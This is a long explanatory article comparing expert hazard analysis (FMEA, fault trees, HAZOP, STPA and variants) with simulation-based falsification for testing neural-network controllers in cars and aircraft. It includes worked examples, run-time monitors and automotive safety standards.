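# Testing learned controllers in simulation without hand-built hazard models

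## Learned controllers, hazard analysis and black-box simulation

A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour depends on a trained neural network, a program whose internal numbers come from examples rather than a programmer's rules. The network may perceive (turn camera images into distances), decide (turn distances into brake commands) or do both. The machine it controls may be a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. Engineers look for failures in such a machine in two broad ways. In hazard analysis, which developed around the missiles and aircraft of the mid-twentieth century, experts write down in advance what can go wrong and why. In black-box simulation testing, a computer repeatedly runs the machine in a simulated world and searches for conditions that make it fail, without anyone having to list the causes beforehand.

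### The closed loop

A car that keeps its distance from the car ahead might use a camera that takes twenty pictures a second, a neural network that estimates the gap from each picture, and a few lines of ordinary code that turn the estimate into braking or acceleration. Braking or accelerating changes the car's speed and therefore the gap, which changes the next picture. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's actions alter what it senses next.

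Developers commonly test a vision network on a fixed collection of images and report its error rate, which is a poor guide to whether the car will crash. Suppose the network misses the car ahead in 1% of images, or 720 of the 72,000 produced in an hour of driving. If the errors are isolated, each lasts a twentieth of a second, and a car at 20 metres per second travels one metre before the next image corrects the mistake. If all 720 errors come in one stretch, say behind a white van in low sun, the network misses the car ahead for 36 seconds. The error rate is the same in both cases. A network can also be slightly wrong on every image while the car remains safe, because the braking code leaves a margin. In addition, the test images come from someone else's driving. A controller that brakes late gets closer to the car ahead than the recorded driver ever did, and then receives images unlike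 any in the collection.

The remedy is to test the whole loop. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the rule that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. The rule concerns both the vehicle and the pedestrians, so the test has to run both. The system under test is the controller and the machine it steers, run together in the simulator.

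### What experts write down

Hazard analysts distinguish harm from the state that leads to it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls the harm a loss and defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. It illustrates this with a nuclear plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and where the nearest town is, which the plant's engineers do not control. For the car in the example, being too close to the vehicle ahead is the hazard and a collision is the loss. Four methods of hazard analysis are in common use, and they differ mostly in where the experts start.

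Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts and dates back to a 1949 weapons procedure, according to Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Experts first list what each component or process step has to do, then the ways it can go wrong (the failure modes). For each failure, they then record the effect, with a severity score from 1 to 10, the cause, with a likelihood score, and the means of detection, with a third score. They multiply the three scores into a risk priority number and address the failures with the highest numbers first. For example, a severity of 9, a likelihood of 3 and a detection score of 4 give a risk priority number of 108. By the usual convention, failures that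 are hard to notice get high detection scores. Because the worksheet covers failures one at a time, it leaves out accidents that need two parts to fail together.

A fault tree runs the other way, from the accident down to the parts. Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, where an accidental launch was one concern. Experts write one undesired event at the top, list what could cause it, join the causes with AND or OR, and repeat until they reach failures of single components. Thomas reproduces an example from the original Bell study. A hot water tank ruptures only if the relief valve fails to lift AND the heating fails to shut off, and the heating fails to shut off if the temperature device, the controller OR the gas valve fails. So there are three smallest combinations of failures that burst the tank, and the relief valve belongs to all of them, so engineers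 know to focus on it. They can also use failure rates to estimate the probability of a rupture. If each of the four parts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, that probability is about three in a million. The estimate depends heavily on the failures being independent. Engineers on the space shuttle Challenger originally counted the primary and backup O-rings as independent, but cold and mechanical pressure affected both at once.

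A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from a deviation, whereas a fault tree starts from a failure. A team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if each quantity were absent, higher or lower than intended, or reversed. Examples include no flow, high pressure and backward flow. For each deviation that makes physical sense, the team records the possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any changes needed.

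Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the four and treats safety as a control problem. Leveson and Thomas motivate it with the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the landing legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, and the noise from the legs was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it.

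An STPA team first lists the losses and hazards, then diagrams the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The team records when each command would be hazardous and writes scenarios that explain how a controller could come to act that way. It assigns no likelihoods. Thomas uses the example of automatic train doors, where the hazards include doors that close on a person, doors that open away from a platform and passengers who cannot get out in an emergency. The command to open can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it when people need to escape, gives it while the train is moving, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or holds it too long. Writing the scenarios seems to be the hardest step. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for them, partly because newcomers get stuck there.

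Leveson and Thomas also claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they advocate the method and their handbook cites presentations at STPA workshops as evidence.

None of these methods can guarantee that the list is complete. Thomas makes this criticism of fault trees in particular, because the analysis takes place in the expert's head and the tree only documents it. He shows part of a real tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system that includes the cases where no conflict alert appears and where the air traffic controller dismisses the alert as false, but omits the case where the controller does not notice the alert. STPA gives experts more guidance, but they still have to think of the scenarios. This is harder for a neural network, which has no inventory of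 parts with familiar ways of failing.

### The black-box problem

Black-box testing still defines the hazard but needs no written account of its causes. In the set-up of Corso and colleagues, the system under test operates in a simulated environment, and a search program called the adversary may disturb that environment at every time step. Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other road users as examples of disturbances. The full sequence of disturbances in one run is *x*. The simulator turns *x* into an outcome *f*(*x*), the record of how everything moved during the run. Because the system and the environment stay fixed, *x* determines the outcome. The outcome has to satisfy a rule called the failure property, written ψ, and a run that breaks this rule is a counterexample.

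The number of possible sequences makes the problem large. If the car ahead can brake, hold its speed or accelerate in each half second of a twenty-second run, there are 3^40 possible runs, about 12 billion billion, which is too many to simulate them all.

The last component is a disturbance model, a probability distribution *p*(*x*) that gives the likelihood of each sequence in real operation. Engineers build it from expert judgement or recorded data. The table gives a simplified example with four possible sequences and invented numbers, in which the gap must never fall below 5 metres. Its last column is explained later.

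| Disturbance sequence *x* | Probability *p*(*x*) | Smallest gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead keeps its speed | 0.900 | 12 m | +7 |
| Car ahead brakes gently | 0.090 | 7 m | +2 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.009 | 3 m | −2 |
| Car ahead brakes hard in fog | 0.001 | 1 m | −4 |

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification is the search for any sequence that makes the system fail:

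$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

Either of the last two rows would do as an answer. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability:

$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that } f(x) \notin \psi$$

Now only hard braking in clear weather will do, at 0.009, although the run in fog ends closer to a crash. Failure probability estimation asks for the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model fails:

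$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the run fails and 0 otherwise. Its average, weighted by *p*, is the failure probability. In the table, this is 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01, or one run in a hundred.

The three tasks serve different people. A developer who wants to find unknown faults needs only falsification. A developer who has found more faults than there is time to fix will want to know which are likely to occur on the road. A regulator deciding whether to certify the machine needs the probability of failure, which usually takes the most computation of the three because rare failures require very many runs to measure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) attempt all three tasks with one program in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. The program repeatedly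 fits a fast statistical approximation of the simulator and uses it to choose which cases to simulate next.

### Robustness, a number to search by

A search that learns only "pass" or "fail" from each run has nothing to go on until it stumbles on a failure. Robustness repairs this by grading how comfortably a run passed or how badly it failed. With a minimum gap of 5 metres, the robustness of a run is its smallest gap minus five:

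$$\rho = \min_t \, d_t - 5$$

where *d*ₜ is the gap at time *t*. A run whose smallest gap is 7 metres scores +2, and one that shrinks to 3 metres scores −2. In the table, gentle braking counts as a pass just as steady driving does, but its score is five points lower, and that tells the search program that braking is a promising thing to vary. It tries harder braking and the score drops below zero. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and Smallbone, the first of whom works at Volvo Cars, describe falsification in just these terms, as optimization over a measure of the distance to violation.

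When a rule has several clauses, engineers write the failure property in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. They then compute the robustness from the formula piece by piece. For example, Corso and colleagues include a formula that forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The aircraft are safe if either distance is large enough, so the robustness at each moment is the larger of the two margins, and the robustness of the run is the lowest of these values over time.

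This example also shows a weakness of the measure. Suppose the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally but only 50 feet apart in altitude. The margins are +2,500 and −50, and the score is the larger one, 2,500. Closing the altitude gap from 50 feet to zero doesn't change the score, so the search gets no information that the altitudes are already dangerous. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate robustness in this way, and suggest rescaling them, which requires knowing their range. The score can also change abruptly, and it can have many local minima, where a search that only accepts lower scores gets stuck because every small change to *x* makes the run safer, even though a quite different *x* would cause a crash.

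Much of the survey concerns programs that avoid getting stuck, and the families of methods it describes differ in how much access to the simulator they need. Optimization methods propose a whole sequence of disturbances, receive a single score and use it to propose a better sequence. They need the least access but have to search the entire space of sequences. Path-planning methods build a sequence step by step to push the simulation into states it has not yet reached, which usually requires replaying a run exactly or restarting it from a chosen state. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, produces a policy that picks the next disturbance from the current situation. It handles long runs and randomness in the simulator well, but it needs many runs and its training is sometimes brittle. To estimate a failure probability, engineers use importance sampling, which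 draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then reweights the results to correct for this.

The same robustness score can also guide the search for the most likely failure, with one change. The program tries to lower a run's robustness as long as the run passes, and to raise the run's probability once it fails. In the toy table, this change would move the search from the run in fog to the run in clear weather.

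### What people still supply

This approach still requires human judgement. Before the first run, somebody has to choose a failure property, a list of disturbances and a simulator. For the two tasks that involve probability, they also have to choose a disturbance model.

The failure property resembles the safety constraints an STPA team writes at the start. Leveson and Thomas derive a safety constraint by inverting a hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a requirement that aircraft maintain it. The collision rule for two aircraft is such a constraint with numerical limits. The search adds the route from normal operation to the violation, which the hazard analyst would have had to imagine. But it looks only for violations of that rule. A car that brakes hard at every shadow, and so never comes within 5 metres of the vehicle ahead, passes the test in the example with a high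 score even if it endangers the driver behind.

The list of disturbances sets a similar limit. If the testers allow the car ahead to brake but leave out low sun, the search will never find the white van failure. If they allow too much, the program finds failures that nobody cares about, such as a pedestrian who sprints into the side of a stationary car. One way to limit this, which Corso and colleagues mention, is to penalize sequences that break set constraints, so that simulated drivers obey traffic laws. This is sensible for some purposes but odd for others, since real drivers break those laws.

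Which failures count as likely depends on the disturbance model. If the table had given fog a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.001, the most likely failure would have been different and the failure probability would have roughly tripled, with no change to the car. The simulator also has to accurately reproduce the conditions that affect the controller. For a neural network that works from camera images, these include how fog looks as well as how much it reduces grip or visibility.

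### Testing and proof

In this field, a black box is a system that testers run and observe without using its internals. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about, and they note that testers may treat a fully documented system this way if the documentation does not help. White-box methods use the internals. The most ambitious of them, formal verification, models the system mathematically and tries to prove that no disturbance can make it break a given rule.

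When such a proof succeeds, it establishes far more than any number of test runs could, at least for the system as modelled. But large systems are difficult to verify because the method has to account for every possible execution. Corso and colleagues wrote at the start of the decade that researchers could verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large. A proof about the braking car would also need a mathematical description of the pictures that a street can produce. Engineers therefore use both approaches where they can. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers sampling-based failure search first and then formal methods.

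Black-box testing cannot guarantee that a system is safe, but it can be used more widely because it needs only a simulator and a way to score runs. Stanford AI Lab points out that this makes it useful to outside bodies that assess a system for a regulator as well as to its designers. One run in which the gap shrinks to 3 metres proves that the simulated car can break the rule. A single run can prove a violation in this way only when the rule forbids something bad. No finite run can refute the statement that the car will eventually reach its destination, since it might still arrive later, so testers add a deadline, such as 100 seconds.

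A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret than one that does. Testers can stop when the estimated failure probability is below an agreed threshold with high confidence, when the sequences they have tried cover the space of possible sequences densely enough, or when further runs no longer reach new simulation states. Meeting any of these criteria is a reason for confidence but doesn't prove that the system is safe. The Stanford researchers list as an open question how sure anyone can be of a system's safety when no failure has been found.

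## A learned braking controller under hand-made hazard analysis

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows the car when a collision is about to happen and the driver has not braked, or has braked too slowly. Conventional versions are common and analysts know their hazards well, so the system is a fair test of whether hazard analysis still works when a neural network decides when to brake. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) made that test without simulation runs or probabilities. They extended a published STPA of emergency braking to cover a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and they call the extended method DeepSTPA.

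Before the case study, Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that had applied STPA to systems with learned parts. In all but two, the analysts had modelled only the finished system in operation, and in none had they looked inside a component. Their diagrams therefore showed a neural network as a single box, like a valve or a radar. Qi and colleagues argue that this hides where a network's faults begin, which may be in its training data, training procedure or design.

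### Writing out an unsafe action

The braking network in the study is a deep Q-network. During training, a program drives a simulated car, receives rewards and penalties, and learns to predict how much reward will follow each possible action, which is called the action's Q-value. In use, the network computes a Q-value for every action and the controller takes the action with the highest, so if braking has a Q-value of 4.1 and coasting has 4.3, the car coasts.

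The analysis begins with three losses: damage to the vehicle, damage to things around it and injury to a person. A car too close to an obstacle to stop is a hazard that can lead to all three. The control structure in the baseline analysis is a short closed loop of sensors, controller and brakes.

DeepSTPA records an unsafe control action in four parts: which controller acts, in which of STPA's four ways the action is unsafe, what the action is, and in what context. The study's main entry for the finished system is brief. It states that the learned component does not provide the correct action signal, and it leaves out the context, which is the part that makes such an entry useful. A full version might read: the braking controller does not command braking while an obstacle is inside the car's stopping distance. That distance depends on the speed *v*, the delay *t* before the brakes take effect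 and the deceleration *a*:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An imaginary car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, stops in 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 metres. The table applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action to this car.

| Type | Unsafe action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking with an obstacle 20 m ahead | The car hits it at 15 m/s; prompt braking would have cut this to about 6 m/s |
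| Provided | Hard braking on an empty road | The car behind may run into it |
| Wrong timing | The brake command comes 12 m from the obstacle | The car hits it at about 12.5 m/s |
| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brakes before the car has stopped | The car rolls on into the obstacle |

An engineer can turn these entries into requirements. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second must command full braking before the gap falls below 25 metres. That requirement is precise enough to serve as a failure property in a simulator. Up to this point, STPA works as well for a network as for ordinary code.

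The analysis becomes difficult when the team has to explain why the controller would withhold the command. An engineer can read ordinary code and find, say, that it discards radar echoes below a certain strength, which tells her which obstacles the car might not brake for. A network's response depends on thousands or millions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from reading them that the car will coast towards a white van in low sun. So the STPA team can name the unsafe action but not the inputs that will lead to it.

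### Into the layers and back to the training

DeepSTPA tries to narrow this gap by looking inside the network and by looking back at how developers made it.

The study also identifies two unsafe actions inside the network. The first concerns the convolutional layer, which slides a small window over its input to pick out features. If the window is too large or moves too far at each step, the layer may extract too little information. The second is a gap between the Q-value that the network estimates for its chosen action and the highest value available. The paper lists four possible causes of this gap: the network generalises poorly to new data, it explored too little or too much during training, it needs more samples than it got, or the rewards came too rarely to learn from. The matching requirements are to augment the training data, balance exploration against exploitation, replay past experience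 during training and add intermediate rewards.

This is ordinary good practice for training such a network, but an engineer who followed all of it would still not know whether the car brakes for the white van. The entry about Q-values also applies to practically every trained Q-network, because the values are estimates. An error in them does no harm as long as the best action still has the highest score. In the example above, the harm depends on whether the true value of coasting is 4.0 or −50, and the analysis provides no way to find situations where it is −50.

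Extending the analysis back to the developers seems more useful. DeepSTPA includes them in the diagram as controllers. They design the reward function and the simulated scenarios, choose the network's architecture and training settings, evaluate the result and deploy it. Each of these control actions can go wrong, and the study gives an incomplete reward function as an example. If the developers penalised collisions and harsh braking but not close approaches, the network might learn to brake at the last moment that works in the simulator, which would be too late on a wet road. An STPA of the finished car would not contain this entry because its diagram leaves out the developers. Including them lets them act on the problem before they train anything.

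Qi and colleagues compare the two methods on six attributes. They rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as partial, and they rate DeepSTPA as more costly and more difficult. They are rating their own method, and the comparison includes no second team of analysts and no accident or test failure that one method predicted and the other missed. They acknowledge that a diagram with more control actions unsurprisingly yields more unsafe ones.

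### Guide words for a network

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted HAZOP into a method called HILLS in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that uses a camera and YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, to find and enter a dock. HILLS splits the analysis into three levels: the whole system, the development of the network, and the network's internal workings.

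The old procedure works at the level of the whole system, where the team doesn't need to know anything about neural networks. The team takes the link from the camera to the detector, applies the guide word "no" and gets "no action". If the vehicle does nothing, the current pushes it off course. One cause is a loss of camera data, and one safeguard is a second guidance system that uses sound.

The traditional guide words are not enough at the other two levels, so HILLS adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). "Wrong label" occurs when the people who label the images make mistakes. It leads to low accuracy, and the remedy is to check the labels. Inside the network, "wrong extracting" leads to wrong outputs, and an unsuitable window size is again one possible cause. Qi and colleagues call these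 deviations latent hazards, because a bad label harms nobody until it affects how a vehicle behaves.

The new words are less useful than the old ones. "Less flow" is useful in a chemical plant because somebody specified the intended flow, and a shortfall suggests a blockage, a leak or a failing pump. "Wrong" adds little beyond the fact that there is a problem. Engineers use HAZOP to find departures from the design intent, but a vision network has no written intent for each picture it may receive, and engineers train one largely because they can't write that intent down.

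HILLS also has to connect its levels to show how a labelling mistake can lead to an erratic course and eventually to a collision. Qi and colleagues propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each link between cause and effect has a conditional probability. The probabilities in their example are illustrative. Experts would have to supply the real ones, and the paper leaves open how they could do so in practice.

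### Failure rates and shared causes

A fault tree needs such numbers from the start, as does the likelihood score in an FMEA. The figures available for a learned system can be far from the ones needed, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) show in a set of template safety arguments for autonomous systems. They wrote these at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They note that a "remote" failure in a conventional risk assessment might have a likelihood of one in 100,000 over a year. For learned sensors, one claim they considered plausible at the time was that a system identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. The first figure measures failures in service, while the second measures detections, only some of which matter for safety, and there is no standard way to convert between them.

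Even with a good error rate, the arithmetic of the tree can go badly wrong. Suppose an emergency-braking network misses an obstacle in one camera frame out of a thousand, and the designers add a rule that the car brakes if either of two successive frames shows the obstacle. In the fault tree, an AND gate joins the two misses. If they are independent, the probability that both occur is

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

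or one in a million. But now suppose that a certain kind of shadow covers the obstacle in 0.09% of encounters and that the network misses every obstacle in such a shadow. Without the shadow, it misses one frame in ten thousand. The error rate for a single frame is still about one in a thousand, but the shadow is there in both frames, so the probability of a double miss is

$$0.0009 + 0.9991 \times 0.0001^2 \approx 0.0009$$

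This is about 900 times the figure in the tree. Adding a third frame would lower the calculated probability by another factor of a thousand but leave the real probability almost unchanged.

Shared causes are an old problem, as the O-rings on Challenger showed, and fault-tree analysts can add one to the tree once they know of it. A box for "shadow on obstacle" above both frames would correct the calculation. An engineer can think of causes that two O-rings might share, such as cold, pressure and poor assembly, but a network's errors can share any visual pattern that the training data covered badly. The analyst usually learns which pattern it was from a failure.

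### What the analysis supplies

Defenders of hazard analysis can accept all of this. They reply that the analysis exists to set requirements and safeguards, which no amount of testing will supply. Simulation can show that the car fails to brake behind a white van, but not whether the engineers should add a radar, lower the maximum speed or keep the car off that road. It can show the failure only if someone has already decided that hitting a van counts as one.

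Bloomfield and colleagues take roughly this position. They list objections that a reviewer might raise against a hazard analysis of a learned system, including that nobody can show the list of hazards to be complete and that the likelihood of a network's failure is hard to quantify. To make the list more complete, they recommend consulting a wide range of experts and using simulation to extend or check the results, since it may uncover causes and even hazards that the experts missed. The designers of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Because the likelihood of failure is hard to quantify, they suggest assuming the worst case or starting with a limited deployment. They add that somebody has to justify the simulator's fitness for this use, which is difficult if its makers never intended it for safety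 work.

The defenders' best evidence may be the analysis in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). The team planned a hypothetical flight test, led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another while a safety pilot sits on board. They listed five kinds of accident, from injury to a failed mission, and six hazards, including too little separation, loss of control, leaving the permitted airspace and manoeuvres violent enough to hurt the pilot.

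In this design the network does not command the aircraft directly. Its command *u*<sub>des</sub> first passes through a run-time monitor, a conventional program that checks it against limits on separation and airspace and sends on the closest command that respects them:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{such that } BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \text{ for every limit } i$$

Here *x* is the state of the aircraft, and each *BC*<sub>i</sub> is a barrier constraint, which limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary. In a simplified version, the permitted closing speed might be a tenth of the remaining margin per second. An aircraft 1,000 feet outside the minimum separation could then close at 100 feet per second, and one 100 feet outside it could close at 10 feet per second. If the network's command is safe, the monitor does not change it. Two more safeguards back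 up the monitor. A second automatic system hands control to the safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as speed or roll, and the pilot can take over at any time.

The STPA changed the design before it was built. The team found that the diagram lacked several signals, including those that tell the crew about the network's status and faults. They also realised that the crew might need to change the airspace limits in flight, and that the test must not start with the aircraft too close to a boundary for the monitor to prevent a violation. After some debate, they decided that the crew's interface should check for this instead of the monitor. They also required that the safety pilot know what the monitor does not cover, such as flying in the other aircraft's jet wash. A simulator search could not have produced these requirements, because there was no system to simulate.

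The team did not need to know when the network would err, because they treated it as a source of possibly bad commands and focused on the safeguards between those commands and the aircraft. But the network, the monitor and the second automatic system all receive the same position reports, so a wrong report can cause errors in all three at once. The analysis therefore requires both aircraft to check the reports for plausibility, and the pilot can also look out of the window.

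### How much a monitor catches

A monitor of this sort offers an attractive way around the problem of testing a network. Engineers estimate how often the controller creates a dangerous situation, and separately estimate the monitor's coverage, the fraction of those situations in which it prevents the accident. Then

$$\text{accident rate} = \text{rate of dangerous situations} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

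Retraining a network can change the coverage of its safety monitor, even when the monitor is conventional and stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, therefore call it an illusory solution to measure the monitor's coverage once and then retrain the network freely. Strigini and a colleague had argued in 2010 that a checker's coverage depends on the program it checks. A monitor catches some kinds of danger more easily than others, and further training changes the mix that reaches it. If the network learns to handle the cases that are easy for the monitor, the monitor is left with the hard ones.

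The team tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single network, trained by reinforcement learning, drove the car from start to finish. The monitor was an ordinary program that tracked obstacles with a separate laser scanner and triggered the emergency brakes. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Any crash counted as a failure. They then replayed each crash and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds, so in this experiment it could prevent accidents but not cause them. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network, the two best, at two levels of traffic.

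| Traffic | Network | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second version | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth version | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second version | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth version | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

With twice the vehicles, the fifth network, which had more training, crashes 26% less often than the second without the monitor but 18% more often with it. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured on the second network still held for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels. The true figure was 0.174.

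The cars in this experiment crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions came from one course of training. The simulated traffic was not based on any estimate of real traffic, so the rates mean little outside the experiment. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have proved that the effect exists, and do not say whether it is common. The monitor did make every version safer, and the fifth version with the monitor was still much safer than the first. But however common the effect is, engineers who cannot rule it out have to test the network and the monitor together after each round of training, which is far more work than testing them separately.

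### The road-vehicle standards

The oldest relevant international standard on how car manufacturers should analyse hazards is ISO 26262, now in its second edition, from 2018. It covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. For each hazard, engineers rate how often the car is in the relevant driving situation, how severe the injuries could be and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm. A lookup table converts the three ratings into a risk level. The lowest level requires only normal quality management. Above it are levels A to D, with D requiring the strictest precautions.

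This fits a broken sensor better than a learned controller. A network that fails to recognise a van in low sun may be running as designed on working hardware. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification or the system's performance is inadequate, or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Unknown hazardous scenarios are hard to analyse by hand because an analyst cannot list them in a table. Developers are supposed to reduce their number by exploring in simulation and on the road until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An automatic search for failures can help, since each counterexample makes an unknown hazardous scenario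 known.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the first of these documents written specifically for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It adds guidance on matters such as training data, network development and monitoring after release, and is meant to be used with the two older standards. In 2026 it is still provisional. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO issues with less international agreement than a full standard requires and must convert or withdraw within six years.

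### Letting programs look for hazards

In *Machine Learning-based Fault Injection for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Oakes, Moradi and colleagues tried to automate part of the analyst's work, the risk ratings in ISO 26262. They tested a conventional adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. To test it, they trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose when the car's speed sensor would stick and at what value. The agent earned more reward for a higher speed, a smaller gap and an earlier crash.

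The engineers chose the fault and the sensor, and set up three scenarios in which the vehicle ahead pulls out to overtake, one on a dry road, one in rain and one on a rainy night. After the search, the program replayed the worst fault in CARLA and rated the run by fixed rules. For example, an impact of 100 g for a hundredth of a second received the highest severity rating, and a gap of less than half a second to the vehicle ahead received the worst controllability rating. All three scenarios needed only normal quality management without the fault, but were rated level D with it. The whole process took around twenty minutes, whereas the manual assessment takes safety engineers hours of discussion.

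It is less clear how much an engineer should conclude from the D rating. The agent's task was to cause the worst crash it could, and the team assigned every scenario the highest exposure rating by hand because such scenarios are quite likely. Exposure describes the driving situation, so the result includes no estimate of how often a speed sensor sticks at the wrong moment. Oakes and colleagues offer the rating as a suggestion for the safety engineer to judge, along with a video of the crash.

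A more open-ended hybrid uses the search itself to identify hazards. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans Finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), Huck, Ledermann and Kröger put a simulated worker into a model of an industrial robot's workplace, where it learns to provoke unsafe situations. Analysts normally look for these situations by imagining where somebody might reach or walk at a bad moment. The simulated worker can try combinations of movements that analysts might not think of, although the designers still decide which movements are possible and which situations count as unsafe. The paper presents the method as a way to catch overlooked hazards early, not as a substitute for a full analysis. Other groups learn the hazard model itself from simulation data.

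Language models can help with the written part of the work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They chose an everyday product to show that hazard analysis can anticipate problems worth preventing even in software that seems harmless. The analysis covered 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 losses, for which the model proposed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, at a cost of less than two dollars. The model then merged these into 50 hazards under human supervision. One of them, which the team says they would not have thought of, was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

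The researchers did not compare the list with one by experienced analysts, so nobody knows what it left out or how many of the 50 hazards deserve attention. They also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They pursued only three of the hazards, and the model suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each, some of them impractical or too expensive. Hong and colleagues conclude that people still have to judge severity and decide where to focus, and they warn that developers without safety training may analyze hazards more superficially. A braking network would add the difficulty that DeepSTPA ran into, because a language model that reads a description of the car can't predict which inputs will make the network fail to brake any better than a human analyst can.

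## Neural controllers on industrial benchmarks: searching for any failure

A hazard analyst can list late braking as a hazard, but can't say which behaviour of the car ahead will make a particular neural network brake too late. Falsification searches for that behaviour by running the system. Researchers often test falsification methods on industrial control models in Simulink, a MathWorks program for drawing control systems as diagrams of connected blocks and simulating them. Because the controller is a separate part of the diagram, researchers can replace it with a neural network without changing the rest of the model.

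One widely used model is MathWorks's adaptive cruise control. The controller receives the speed of the car ahead (the lead car) and the gap to it, and outputs an acceleration. The conventional version uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next few seconds of driving from equations of motion.

### One search from start to finish

The tester first writes the failure property. Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, require the controlled car to keep a minimum gap throughout a 50-second run:

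$$\square_{[0,50]}\left(D_{\text{rel}} \ge D_{\text{safe}} + 1.4\,v\right)$$

The square means "at every moment", and its subscript gives the period in seconds. *D*<sub>rel</sub> is the gap, *v* is the controlled car's speed, and *D*<sub>safe</sub> is a safety distance that depends on the cars' relative speed. If *D*<sub>safe</sub> is 10 metres, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has to stay 38 metres behind the lead car. The robustness of a run is its smallest margin over this requirement:

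$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 50} \left( D_{\text{rel}}(t) - D_{\text{safe}}(t) - 1.4\,v(t) \right)$$

A run in which the gap shrinks to 36 metres at that speed scores −2 and counts as a failure, even though the cars are far from colliding.

The tester then chooses what to vary, which in this model is the motion of the lead car. If the tester divides the run into ten stretches and picks one acceleration for each, an input is a list of ten numbers. The search needs limits on these numbers but no probabilities, so a lead car that alternates between full throttle and hard braking counts as much as one in ordinary traffic. (Adaptive stress testing adds the probabilities.)

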